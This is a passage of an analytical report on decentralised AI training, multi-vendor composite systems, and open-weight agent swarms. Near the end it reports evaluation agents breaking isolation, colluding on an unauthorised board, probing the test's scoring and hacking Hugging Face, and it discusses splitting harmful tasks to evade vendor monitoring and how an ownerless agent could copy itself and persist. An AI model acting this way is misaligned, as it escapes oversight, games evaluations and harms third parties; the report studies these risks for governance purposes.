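He does describe one way a government could stop a run in an emergency. It could join the network repeatedly, submit harmful updates and accept the financial penalties. A network that pays for computation must check that its members did the work, but nobody has an efficient way to prove this for very large models, partly because rounding can give two computers slightly different results even when both did the work. One alternative is to make members pay a deposit, recheck a small sample of their work and destroy the deposit of anyone caught cheating. If faking a piece of work saves a dollar and the network rechecks one piece in a hundred, a deposit of about $100 makes cheating unprofitable. That wouldn't deter a government willing to lose its deposits to stop the run.

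This sabotage would stop working if the network acquired an efficient and nearly perfect way to check contributors' work, so an improvement that protects honest contributors would also remove a way to stop the run. Sabotage also wouldn't affect a finished model, because bad updates can harm a model only during training. Long thinks that in the worst case outsiders might have to physically disrupt the communication infrastructure.

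### How much of this exists

Long lists five properties that training on this scale needs, before anyone even tries to make the weights unextractable:

- Ordinary internet connections are fast enough.
- The model can be much larger than any one member's machine could hold.
- Members can come and go without disrupting training.
- Training survives some deliberately malicious members, with no central computer in charge.
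- Members can use machines and connections of different speeds.

In 2024 Long knew of no system that combined all five. Covenant-72B has since demonstrated the third convincingly, and the first at least for contributors with good connections. It did not attempt the second, since every contributor held the whole model, and it could show little of the fifth because it required at least eight B200s. For the fourth, it had some protection against malicious members, but this depended on the validator, a kind of central computer that Long's definition rules out.

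The Pluralis-8B run came closer to his design because it combined split layers, consumer GPUs and frequent departures. But Pluralis's own machines did most of the training early on, so the run was a weak test of whether such a network could operate without its founder. The model was also far too small to show that the method works at the frontier.

Nobody has convincingly demonstrated unextractable weights. Long's paper states the requirement but leaves the mechanism to later work, and splitting the model into pieces is not enough. If a finished model is split into eight pieces and the network gives each new machine one piece at random, someone who keeps registering machines will collect all eight after about 22 registrations on average, which would cost far less than training the model again. A secure network would have to hide the pieces from the machines that calculate with them, or make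 them useless outside the network some other way.

Without unextractable weights, the network would have much the same problem as any publisher of open weights. One thief could release the model, and the members could not then shut it down even if they all agreed to.

### Whether shared control would be safer

Long nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. In his view, if a few companies supply the models that teach children and answer everyone's questions, they gain enormous influence over what people believe. Shared ownership would spread that influence and let small countries help shape models they could never afford to train alone. Long also expects the race between companies to ease, since they would achieve more by pooling their computers than by competing.

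He also argues that a developer would find it harder to hide a harmful behaviour in the model, because the public would know the data and the training method. Nobody could remove the weights, so nobody could privately strip out the safeguards, as people can with an open-weight model. Any modification would need the members' agreement.

The point about safeguards is good if the weights really are unextractable. But Long goes too far when he claims transparency would remove all risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. Researchers can read every document a model was trained on and still fail to predict what it will do, and a malicious contributor might add a behaviour that appears nowhere in the published training recipe.

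Transparency also doesn't let anyone stop a training run. A thousand members might watch a model become dangerous while each could unplug only one machine. Shared governance could solve this if the members agreed in advance that a vote would shut the network down, but if ownership is proportional to computation, the members with the most income to lose would have the most votes. Pooling might not end the race either, because several networks could compete with one another and with the existing companies. Pluralis's business depends on people accepting these networks, which is a reason to check Long's optimistic conclusions with particular care. His account of the No-Off Problem is more persuasive, partly because it runs against that interest.

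### The split between Covenant AI and Bittensor

Bittensor, a shared network, has already had a serious dispute over who controls it. On 9 April 2026, about a month after presenting Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). He wrote that Bittensor's promise that no single entity controlled it was "a lie".

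Dare mainly criticized Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder. He claimed that Steeves in effect controlled the three-member group that approves changes to the network and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by stopping the token rewards to its *subnets* (sections of the network devoted to particular kinds of work), taking away its power to moderate its own chat channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing token sales to put pressure on the company.

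Steeves denied this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as writing, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions", meaning the rewards. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sale reduced their rewards just as anyone else's would have. He put the amount at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily prevented Dare from deleting posts, but said he did so only because Dare was removing honest criticism. He responded to the claim about infrastructure with "Not even sure what this one means."

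He did not answer the claim that he controlled the three-member group. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German report from the time, found no independent confirmation of Covenant AI's allegations.

The network's own documentation supports much of Dare's complaint about its structure. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, changes to the software are controlled by a "Triumvirate", a joint account with three keys, all held by the Opentensor Foundation. Token holders have no vote on the blockchain, and the network has removed an earlier senate that could vote. A very small group can therefore change the rules for everyone, though this doesn't prove that Steeves controls all three keys. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* reports that Steeves later conceded in an essay that Bittensor is not decentralised in the way Bitcoin is.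 He argued that decentralising too early would lock in mediocrity.

A subnet's rewards depend on trading in its tokens, so a large enough investor can reduce them by selling, without any special privilege. In the dispute over rewards, Steeves may therefore be telling the truth about his technical powers, and Dare may also be right that one man's sales could hurt Dare's company.

Dare also had considerable power. Within hours of his announcement, he sold about 37,000 TAO (Bittensor's currency) worth of subnet tokens for roughly $10 million, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*. TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours. He also held the owner's key to each subnet, which nobody could transfer. According to Steeves's account in TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*, Dare therefore kept collecting 18% of the rewards after he left.

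Reports disagree about how the abandoned subnets came back. BlockEden.xyz says contributors restarted all three from the public code with no central operator, which would be good evidence that a collective project can survive losing its coordinator. But TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reports that Steeves rebuilt the training subnet from scratch four days after Covenant AI left. For that subnet, TAO Daily's account is more convincing, because it quotes Steeves's messages about his plans for it and the new system works differently from the old one. If it is right, the subnet's return depended less on the public code than on a co-founder with the money and standing to start again. Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere.

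Steeves's remedy for the ownership problem, called *conviction*, gives people who lock up their tokens for a long time a claim to choose who runs a subnet, so an owner who leaves can lose the subnet. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* adds that such takeovers could begin only after the holders of the three keys issue a further command.

A wider reform would let up to 32 large token holders and subnet owners review the Triumvirate's decisions. After two of the Triumvirate's three members approved a change, the reviewers would have one to two days to cancel it by a 51% vote, unless 75% of them voted to speed it up. This system was not yet in operation as of August 2026, according to Bittensor's *Governance Plan*. It would give outsiders a real check on the founders, but it could also delay emergency software changes that the three keyholders can now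 make on their own.

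## Combining models from several vendors into one system

Owners who train a model together have to agree on rules, pay one another and guard against cheating. Someone who combines finished models needs only an account with each vendor, money for the bills and an orchestrator to divide up the work.

### How an orchestrator works

Suppose a transport authority asks a composite system why its buses ran late last year. The orchestrator, often a language model itself, first splits the work into cleaning up the timetable data, measuring where the delays began, and searching the local news for roadworks and strikes. It then routes each task to a suitable model. A cheap model can probably clean up the data, while the analysis might go to a model that is good at programming.

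For the harder parts, the orchestrator can collect several candidate answers, either from different models or by asking one model repeatedly, and must then choose among them. This is easy if a program can check the answers, for instance by confirming that the delays on each route add up to the known total. Otherwise, the orchestrator can take the most common answer or have another model read all the candidates and choose one. Finally, it merges the chosen answers into one report.

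Many systems use only some of these steps. A simple router sends each question to one model and returns its answer. Such a system only chooses among complete answers, so it cannot solve a problem that all its models get wrong. A system that splits the work or merges the answers sometimes can, because each model only has to get its own part right.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any task people routinely do, a lower bar than superintelligence. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues argued that AGI might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They call this *patchwork AGI*.

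Today's models have uneven skills. A model may solve a doctoral-level science problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and instructions, so one agent can often do what another can't. If agents could find each other and hand over work, the network might have far fewer gaps in ability than any of its members. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already make it easier to connect agents to tools and to one another.

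The economic argument is that most tasks do not need the best model, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a market with very many specialised agents and increasingly sophisticated programs to direct work among them. How fast this market grows would depend on the cost of connecting agents. If that cost fell almost to zero, the network could grow in complexity faster than anyone could build safeguards for it.

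This explains why many specialised agents would exist better than it explains why the network would become general before any single model did. A company can save money by sending easy jobs to cheap models even if one expensive model is better at everything. For patchwork AGI to come first, the other agents must add something that the best model lacks. Specialised skill may not be enough, since single models keep improving. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, and the leading models of late 2026 manage much longer ones. Access seems a more durable advantage, since a hospital's agent can read records that no outside model may see, however capable.

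A network of agents could become generally intelligent gradually, as the agents accumulate skills, or suddenly, if somebody added a much better orchestrator. It might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could buy skills directly from one another. People who set out to build AGI from parts could at least add safeguards as they went. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a network that becomes generally intelligent without anyone intending or noticing it.

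#### How anyone would know

Their main criterion is that the network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough different kinds of thinking to count as general. To apply it, they suggest tracking three things:

- the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can do
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- whether the pattern of messages settles into stable, busy clusters, which they call "intelligence cores"

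They accept that superhuman capability may not arrive at a clear moment, in which case the growth rate would be more informative than any fixed threshold.

A vendor can see the requests that reach its own models, but not what its customers do with the answers or which other models they use. To find an intelligence core in the network, an observer would need message records from many companies, and no one currently has them.

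#### The market sandbox

Tomašev and colleagues propose solving this by having agents trade services inside a controlled market. The market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and its operators would monitor every channel in or out. To enter, an agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. Before taking on a risky job, it would deposit money, which it would lose if an overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently.

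Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, one group of agents began to monopolise the computing power. Agents would also pay fees for problems they cause others. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a high fee, because they make everyone else's searches slower and less accurate.

The sandbox would give each agent an identifiable owner and give someone a view of the whole. But the market is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every channel for doing so is also a way for a dangerous capability to escape. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have solved it. They also admit that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut careful ones. They propose a safety certificate that would let careful agents charge more, which works only if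 customers value it or governments require it.

The sandbox would also do little about one person who buys access to several models and combines them at home, because that person does not need a market for agents.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a system can gain by choosing among several models' answers. Suppose three models each solve 60% of a set of tasks. A judge finds a right answer 80% of the time when at least one exists. If the models fail independently, all three fail on 0.4³ = 6.4% of the tasks, so the system solves

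0.8 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 75%.

Now suppose that 20% of the tasks defeat all three models, perhaps because the models learned the same mistake from the same web pages. Each model still solves 60% of all tasks, so it must solve 75% of the tasks outside this group. If the models' failures on those tasks are independent, the system solves

0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³) ≈ 63%.

The first 0.8 is the judge's success rate, and the second is the share of tasks that at least one model has a chance of solving. The system now beats a single model by 3 percentage points instead of 15.

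Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a general formula for this kind of shared failure. If a share π of the tasks defeats every model, and each of m models independently fails on a share α of the rest, then

share of tasks that all the models fail = π + (1 − π) × αᵐ.

As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but π stays the same. In the example, even a thousand models would raise the system's score only to 64%, while a perfect judge would raise it to 79% with the original three models. A judge that found the right answer less than 76% of the time would make the system worse than any one of its models.

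The example assumes equally skilled models and divides tasks neatly into those that every model fails and those on which models fail independently. Real models and tasks are more varied. The system in the example also only picks answers, so it gets no benefit from splitting or merging the work. Finally, the example gives the judge a fixed 80% success rate, even though a judge can't choose wrongly when all three answers are right. If that rate applied only to mixes of right and wrong answers, the system would solve about 79% of tasks in the first case and 70% in the second.

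### Land's system for ARC-AGI-2

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built by an independent researcher to solve visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it correctly to a new grid within two guesses.

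In February 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced that Land's system had solved 72.9% of a set of unpublished puzzles, at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. This was the highest score on its verified leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro came second with 54.2%, at $15.72 per puzzle. Poetiq, another outside company, came third with 54.0%, using a system it had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Land used models from three vendors. On a hard puzzle, the system collected 21 candidate answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the model read the grids as text, in others it looked at a slightly distorted picture of them, and in others it wrote a program to transform them. If the early answers largely agreed, the system skipped the remaining attempts to save money.

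Three copies of GPT-5.2 then acted as judges. Each read all the candidates and the reasoning behind them, then gave two points to its first choice and one point to its second. The system submitted the two grids with the most points as its guesses. Land also tried a panel of judges from all three vendors, but it did worse.

The judges were useful because the most popular answer to a hard puzzle was often wrong. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on a wrong answer and another eight agreed on a different wrong answer. Only one candidate was right, and the judges included its answer in their guesses. On the public version of the test, which has 167 grids, the judges got seven more right than a majority vote would have.

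At least one candidate was right on 144 of those grids, and the judges found a right answer on all but 17 of them, or 88%. That is somewhat better than the judge in the worked example, although these judges had two guesses. On one other grid, all 29 candidates were wrong, and a judge assembled the right answer from parts of several. Merging can therefore solve a grid that no single member solved, but here it did so only once.

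It is unclear how much of the improvement came from mixing vendors. Land never ran the system with one vendor's models removed, partly because a full run cost about $2,400. On its own, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting solved 52.9% of the unpublished puzzles for $1.90 each. Much of the gain may have come from asking it 21 times in different ways and comparing the results. Mixing probably helped somewhat, since Land found that Claude was the only model to solve several tasks by reasoning in text, and that Google's and OpenAI's models solved different puzzles from pictures.

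The system lost its lead within days, when Google reported 84.6% for a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which comes from a single vendor. Land noted that scores on this test sometimes nearly doubled from one generation of models to the next, and he expected the gap between a combined system and the best model in it to narrow.

### Models that fail together

The worked example depends heavily on how often different models fail on the same tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied this with more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time.

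More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. An orchestrator that uses the best model from each vendor therefore gets less variety than users might expect. Shared mistakes also make models worse at judging each other's work, because a model tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

Models from different vendors also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and reports an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The usual figure among human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which used questions from a forecasting tournament, therefore recommends adding a less similar model of about equal skill instead of asking the best model again.

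A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when models share their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this figure overstates the group's knowledge because, with 15 models answering a multiple-choice question, some will be right by luck.

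Chen tested how much luck matters by giving models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With the options shown, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same ten questions. In a separate test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, the best model solved 83.6%, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). That is about two and a half times the number predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

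These rates are well below the 20% in the worked example, but Chen used far more than three models, and a small group will have more failures in common. The counts are also small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the rates make it implausible that the best models fail independently.

Even when some model has the right answer, it is hard to know which one. Chen tried four routers on a group of 15 models, and the best captured about 9% of the possible gain, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Another router, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, chose the strongest model every time. On the harder test, majority votes among three models scored on average 10 points below the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were about equally skilled, a mixed group beat repeated attempts by the best model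 by 2.7 points on average.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If all pairs of models are equally correlated, the group's error rate can level off above zero no matter how many models are added.

### When a team beats one agent

Votes and judges only choose among complete answers, but agents can also divide up a longer task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google and MIT, reports 260 experiments comparing a single agent with four types of team on six kinds of work, including financial analysis, web research and programming. In one type the agents worked separately, in another they debated as equals, in a third they reported to an orchestrator, and in the fourth they reported to an orchestrator and also talked directly with each other. Each team had the same total computing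 budget as the single agent, so it could not outperform it just by doing more work.

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but results varied widely by task. For financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, an improvement of about 81%. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at the company's operations. For planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft, every type of team did worse than the single agent, and agents that worked separately did 70% worse. Each step depends on the one before, so a single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials and make the object. The teams assigned agents to check things that every agent could already see.

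Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explained less than half of the variation in performance. If the threshold holds, teamwork will help on fewer tasks as models improve. The study reports results separately for each vendor's models, so it provides little evidence about the value of mixing vendors.

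The equal budgets make this a fair test of efficiency, but a prohibition has to account for what people can achieve if they are willing to pay more. Land spent about ten times as much per puzzle on the public test as one GPT-5.2 attempt cost on the unpublished test. That would be wasteful for most businesses, but someone who wanted a dangerous capability might pay it.

### Who could have foreseen the combined ability

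So far, composite systems have outperformed the best single models on particular kinds of task, often at considerable expense. No study here shows a combination that is better at everything. Land's case shows that an outsider can achieve performance that no vendor had demonstrated with its own products. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each have tested their own models thoroughly without learning what the models would do together.

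Combining models matters less now than it might, because the next generation of single models can quickly overtake a combination, as Deep Think did. A ban on training stronger models would remove that competition, so a good combination might stay ahead for years. People who wanted more capability would have a strong incentive to improve their orchestrators. The models' shared failures would limit the gains from choosing among their answers, but people could still divide up the work or give agents better tools.

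The vendors could foresee that customers would combine their models, but they could not test every combination. The 67 models in Chen's study alone can form 47,905 different groups of three, and varying the instructions or tools would add more combinations. Each vendor also sees only its own model's part of the work. Anthropic's model supplied one of Land's 29 candidates, from which Anthropic would have learned almost nothing about the system. OpenAI was better placed to understand it, since its model supplied most of the candidates and did all the judging, but the official test used a setting under which OpenAI retains no data. An orchestrator could also make harmful use harder for a vendor to detect by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

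The person who builds the orchestrator knows more about the combined system than any of the vendors, and can foresee much more. Land chose the models, wrote the instructions and measured the results on public puzzles. A builder like him can test the whole system before anyone else uses it, and can change or withdraw it if the results are alarming. (Whether the law would treat him as a developer is a separate matter.) He still can't anticipate everything, especially if users connect the system to new tools.

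The spontaneous network that Tomašev and colleagues describe might have no single builder. Each agent's owner would know what that agent could do and perhaps which other agents it hired. A company that ran a directory of agents would know more, and anyone who introduced a powerful new orchestrator could expect the network's abilities to increase suddenly. But if the agents found and hired one another directly, perhaps nobody would have enough information to foresee what they could do together.

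## Agent swarms built on open-weight models

The vendors behind a composite system can at least close a customer's account. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone with suitable hardware can run as many copies as they can afford and connect them to one another.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it or see who runs the copies, how many are running or what they are used for. If criminals use the model to break into hospital computers, the developer has no records to search for similar requests and no accounts to ban. It can release a safer version, but the criminals will keep the old one.

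The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, says open-weight models pose a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can often stop an open model from refusing harmful requests with only a little retraining. When AISI tested recent open models on hacking tasks, their safeguards did little to hinder the tests.

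AISI also lists benefits of open models. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone. It can also rely on the model because no company can change or withdraw it, which is the same reason criminals can rely on one.

A licence gives the developer limited influence. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to TechInformed, the licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but exempts people who use the model only internally. Moonshot may learn about some of the large hosting companies, but it cannot see private use.

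### How far open models lag behind closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had been about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so open models were not steadily catching up.

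In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, but the estimate covers only hacking skills. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it used fewer tests. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. However, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October 2026, which casts some doubt on whether the gap is still closing.

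A few months can make a large difference in AI capability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Real companies would be harder targets because nobody defended the simulated network.

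However, the agencies tested the closed models without the safeguards that the public versions have. A criminal may get more help from an open model that attempts the attack than from a better closed model that refuses.

Open models can also take surprisingly little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill. It scores 148 on the Capabilities Index, while GPT-5, which probably took about ten times as much compute, scores 150. Running a hundred copies of Kimi K2.5 together does not add to its training compute, so a swarm would still be below the threshold.

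### How one operator runs a swarm

*SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm narrowly, as an orchestrator that creates other agents during a task and has them work in parallel. Kimi K2.5 fits this definition well, and Moonshot has published more about how its swarm works than most companies have about theirs.

Suppose a user wants the opening hours and ticket prices of 200 museums. A single agent would visit the museums' websites one after another, and its limited working memory would fill with old pages. Kimi K2.5 can instead act as an orchestrator and create 20 *sub-agents*, copies of the model with their own instructions and memory. Each looks up ten museums and returns only the hours and prices. The orchestrator then merges the lists. Nobody has to decide in advance how many sub-agents to create or what each should do.

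Moonshot taught the model to do this through reinforcement learning, as its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains. It trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed. A correct final answer does not prove that every sub-agent worked well, so if Moonshot had rewarded them all together, it might have reinforced some bad work. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of sub-agents that finish their tasks) + (quality of the final result).

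Without the first part of the reward, the orchestrator tended to end up doing everything itself. With only the first and last parts, it could earn rewards by creating many useless sub-agents, so the second part rewards finished work. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end of training only the final result counted.

Moonshot also limited how long the swarm could take, which it measured in *critical steps*:

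critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest sub-agent in stage t).

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, and they need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage takes 1 + 40 = 41 critical steps, although the agents take 63 steps in total. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a new task would not make the stage faster. Splitting the 40-step task equally between two sub-agents would reduce the critical steps to 21. The limit on critical steps therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly.

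Moonshot compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three tests:

| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (large collections of facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The BrowseComp result makes the swarm look better than it is. When Moonshot gave the single agent a simple way to discard its history as its memory filled up, the agent scored 74.9, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Moonshot designed its own test to reward dividing up the work, so a large gain there is unsurprising. The speedup is more impressive, since the swarm reached the same quality on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster.

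Moonshot reported these figures itself, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the company has not released enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the training. Still, the swarm slightly outscored GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading closed model at the time, which scored 77.9 on BrowseComp. A swarm can make up for an open model's lag on some kinds of search, at least until the owners of closed models run them as swarms too.

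A Kimi K2.5 swarm can have up to 100 sub-agents and take up to 1,500 steps. The next version, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 and 4,000. A K2.6 swarm that reached both limits would average about 13 steps per sub-agent, so the largest swarms seem better suited to many short tasks than to a few long ones. K2.6 also has an experimental feature, Claw Groups, that lets people and other vendors' agents join.

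The person who gave the orchestrator its task is in charge of this kind of swarm. If that person stops the orchestrator, the sub-agents receive no more work. Moonshot can also stop the swarm if it runs on Moonshot's servers.

### Thousands of operators on Moltbook

Nobody was in charge of all the agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Humans could read the site but were not supposed to post. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent on its owner's computer. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that owners could connect OpenClaw to closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Moltbook was therefore not purely an open-weight case, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have cut off some of the agents.

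Within days, agents on the site appeared to have founded a religion, invented a secret language and written manifestos against humanity. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, which made it look like an early version of the network in the patchwork AGI hypothesis. But *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) recounts that security researchers traced the agents to only about 17,000 human owners. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

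In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how much the agents were doing by themselves. OpenClaw agents check the site on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. A person who keeps telling an agent to post will make its timing irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. The result is about 0.2 for gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours, and about 1.1 for gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours. Li treated results below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and results above 1 as a sign of human influence.

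Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% seemed autonomous and 54.8% seemed human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also looked for the first post on each of six widely noticed topics, and none of those posts came from a clearly autonomous account. The religion started with an account that posted irregularly. Accounts probably wrote about "my human" because the site's instructions used the phrase. Four accounts, probably under common control, posted about a third of all comments, nearly all on one day.

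Li's percentages are rough because they rely on the timing of posts. An agent can follow a regular schedule while posting exactly what its owner told it to, and an agent that posts only when it finds something interesting will look irregular. Other signs of human influence that Li looked for in the posts, such as advertising, did not match the timing results. The main remaining check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. But Li reports in one place that the human-influenced agents came back first and in another that the autonomous ones did.

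Li recounts evidence against the viral stories that doesn't depend on these percentages. A security flaw had let people post as any agent, and a researcher found that several famous screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

The agents interacted, but not very deeply. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on one of the first agent's posts in return about 1% of the time. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with potentially risky instructions were more likely to attract objections from other agents, which might suggest that a population of agents can restrain its members. However, the study covered only what the agents wrote, so it could not show whether any agents followed the instructions anyway.

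Moltbook also had a central point of control. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the standard setup told each agent to download an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and follow it. The site's operators could have changed what agents did on thousands of private computers by editing this file. A network in which agents contacted one another directly would have no such file.

Moltbook is good evidence that thousands of strangers will connect their agents within days, even without being paid, but much weaker evidence that those agents can achieve anything together.

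### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that agents can organise themselves comes from a swarm that belonged entirely to one company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

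Nobody had asked the agents to work together, so a dangerous collective may form without anyone setting out to build one. But these agents were all taking part in the same evaluation, which gave them an unusually good reason to share what they found. Agents owned by strangers and doing unrelated jobs would probably have less to cooperate on. The incident also involved closed models, so it doesn't prove that open ones would coordinate as well.

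Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI owned the whole swarm, yet it took a week after the attack ended to recognise the agents as its own. Once it knew, it could stop them itself, and METR could study their messages and reasoning. Hugging Face and the American authorities also knew which company was accountable for the attack.

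Suppose instead that 1,200 people had each run one of these agents at home on the same open model. Hugging Face would have had to trace connections from hundreds of places, and perhaps nobody would have had a full record of the messages. Many owners would not have known their agents were involved, and could truthfully have told investigators that they had only asked for something harmless.

Stopping the attack would have required persuading each owner to switch off their agent. Even if 95% of the 700 owners had done so, 35 agents would have kept running, and their owners could have started more.

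Hugging Face would then have relied more on its own defences. In the actual incident, it used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Published weights can therefore help a swarm's victim as well as its operators.

### What an agent would need to persist without an owner

All the agents described so far had owners. An agent could lose its owner if the owner set it up with some money and disappeared, or if it copied itself to a machine without permission.

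AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models' success rate on simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. Today's models would presumably do better, but success rates on separate tasks can still overstate the chance of completing all of them. If an agent needed to complete five steps in a row and had a 60% chance at each, it would succeed only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time.

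Open weights make it much easier for an agent to get a copy of the model it runs on, because it can download the weights like anyone else. An agent that runs on a closed model would have to steal them from a company that guards them.

The agent would then need a computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Even stored at 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly filling the memory of the eight B200s that each Covenant-72B contributor had to supply. At Cruz's price of about $50 an hour, rent would be roughly $440,000 a year. The agent would have to earn this money, get it from a supporter, or use somebody else's machines without paying.

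A smaller model would be much cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. An ownerless agent could therefore save nearly all of the rent by using a model about a year behind the best ones.

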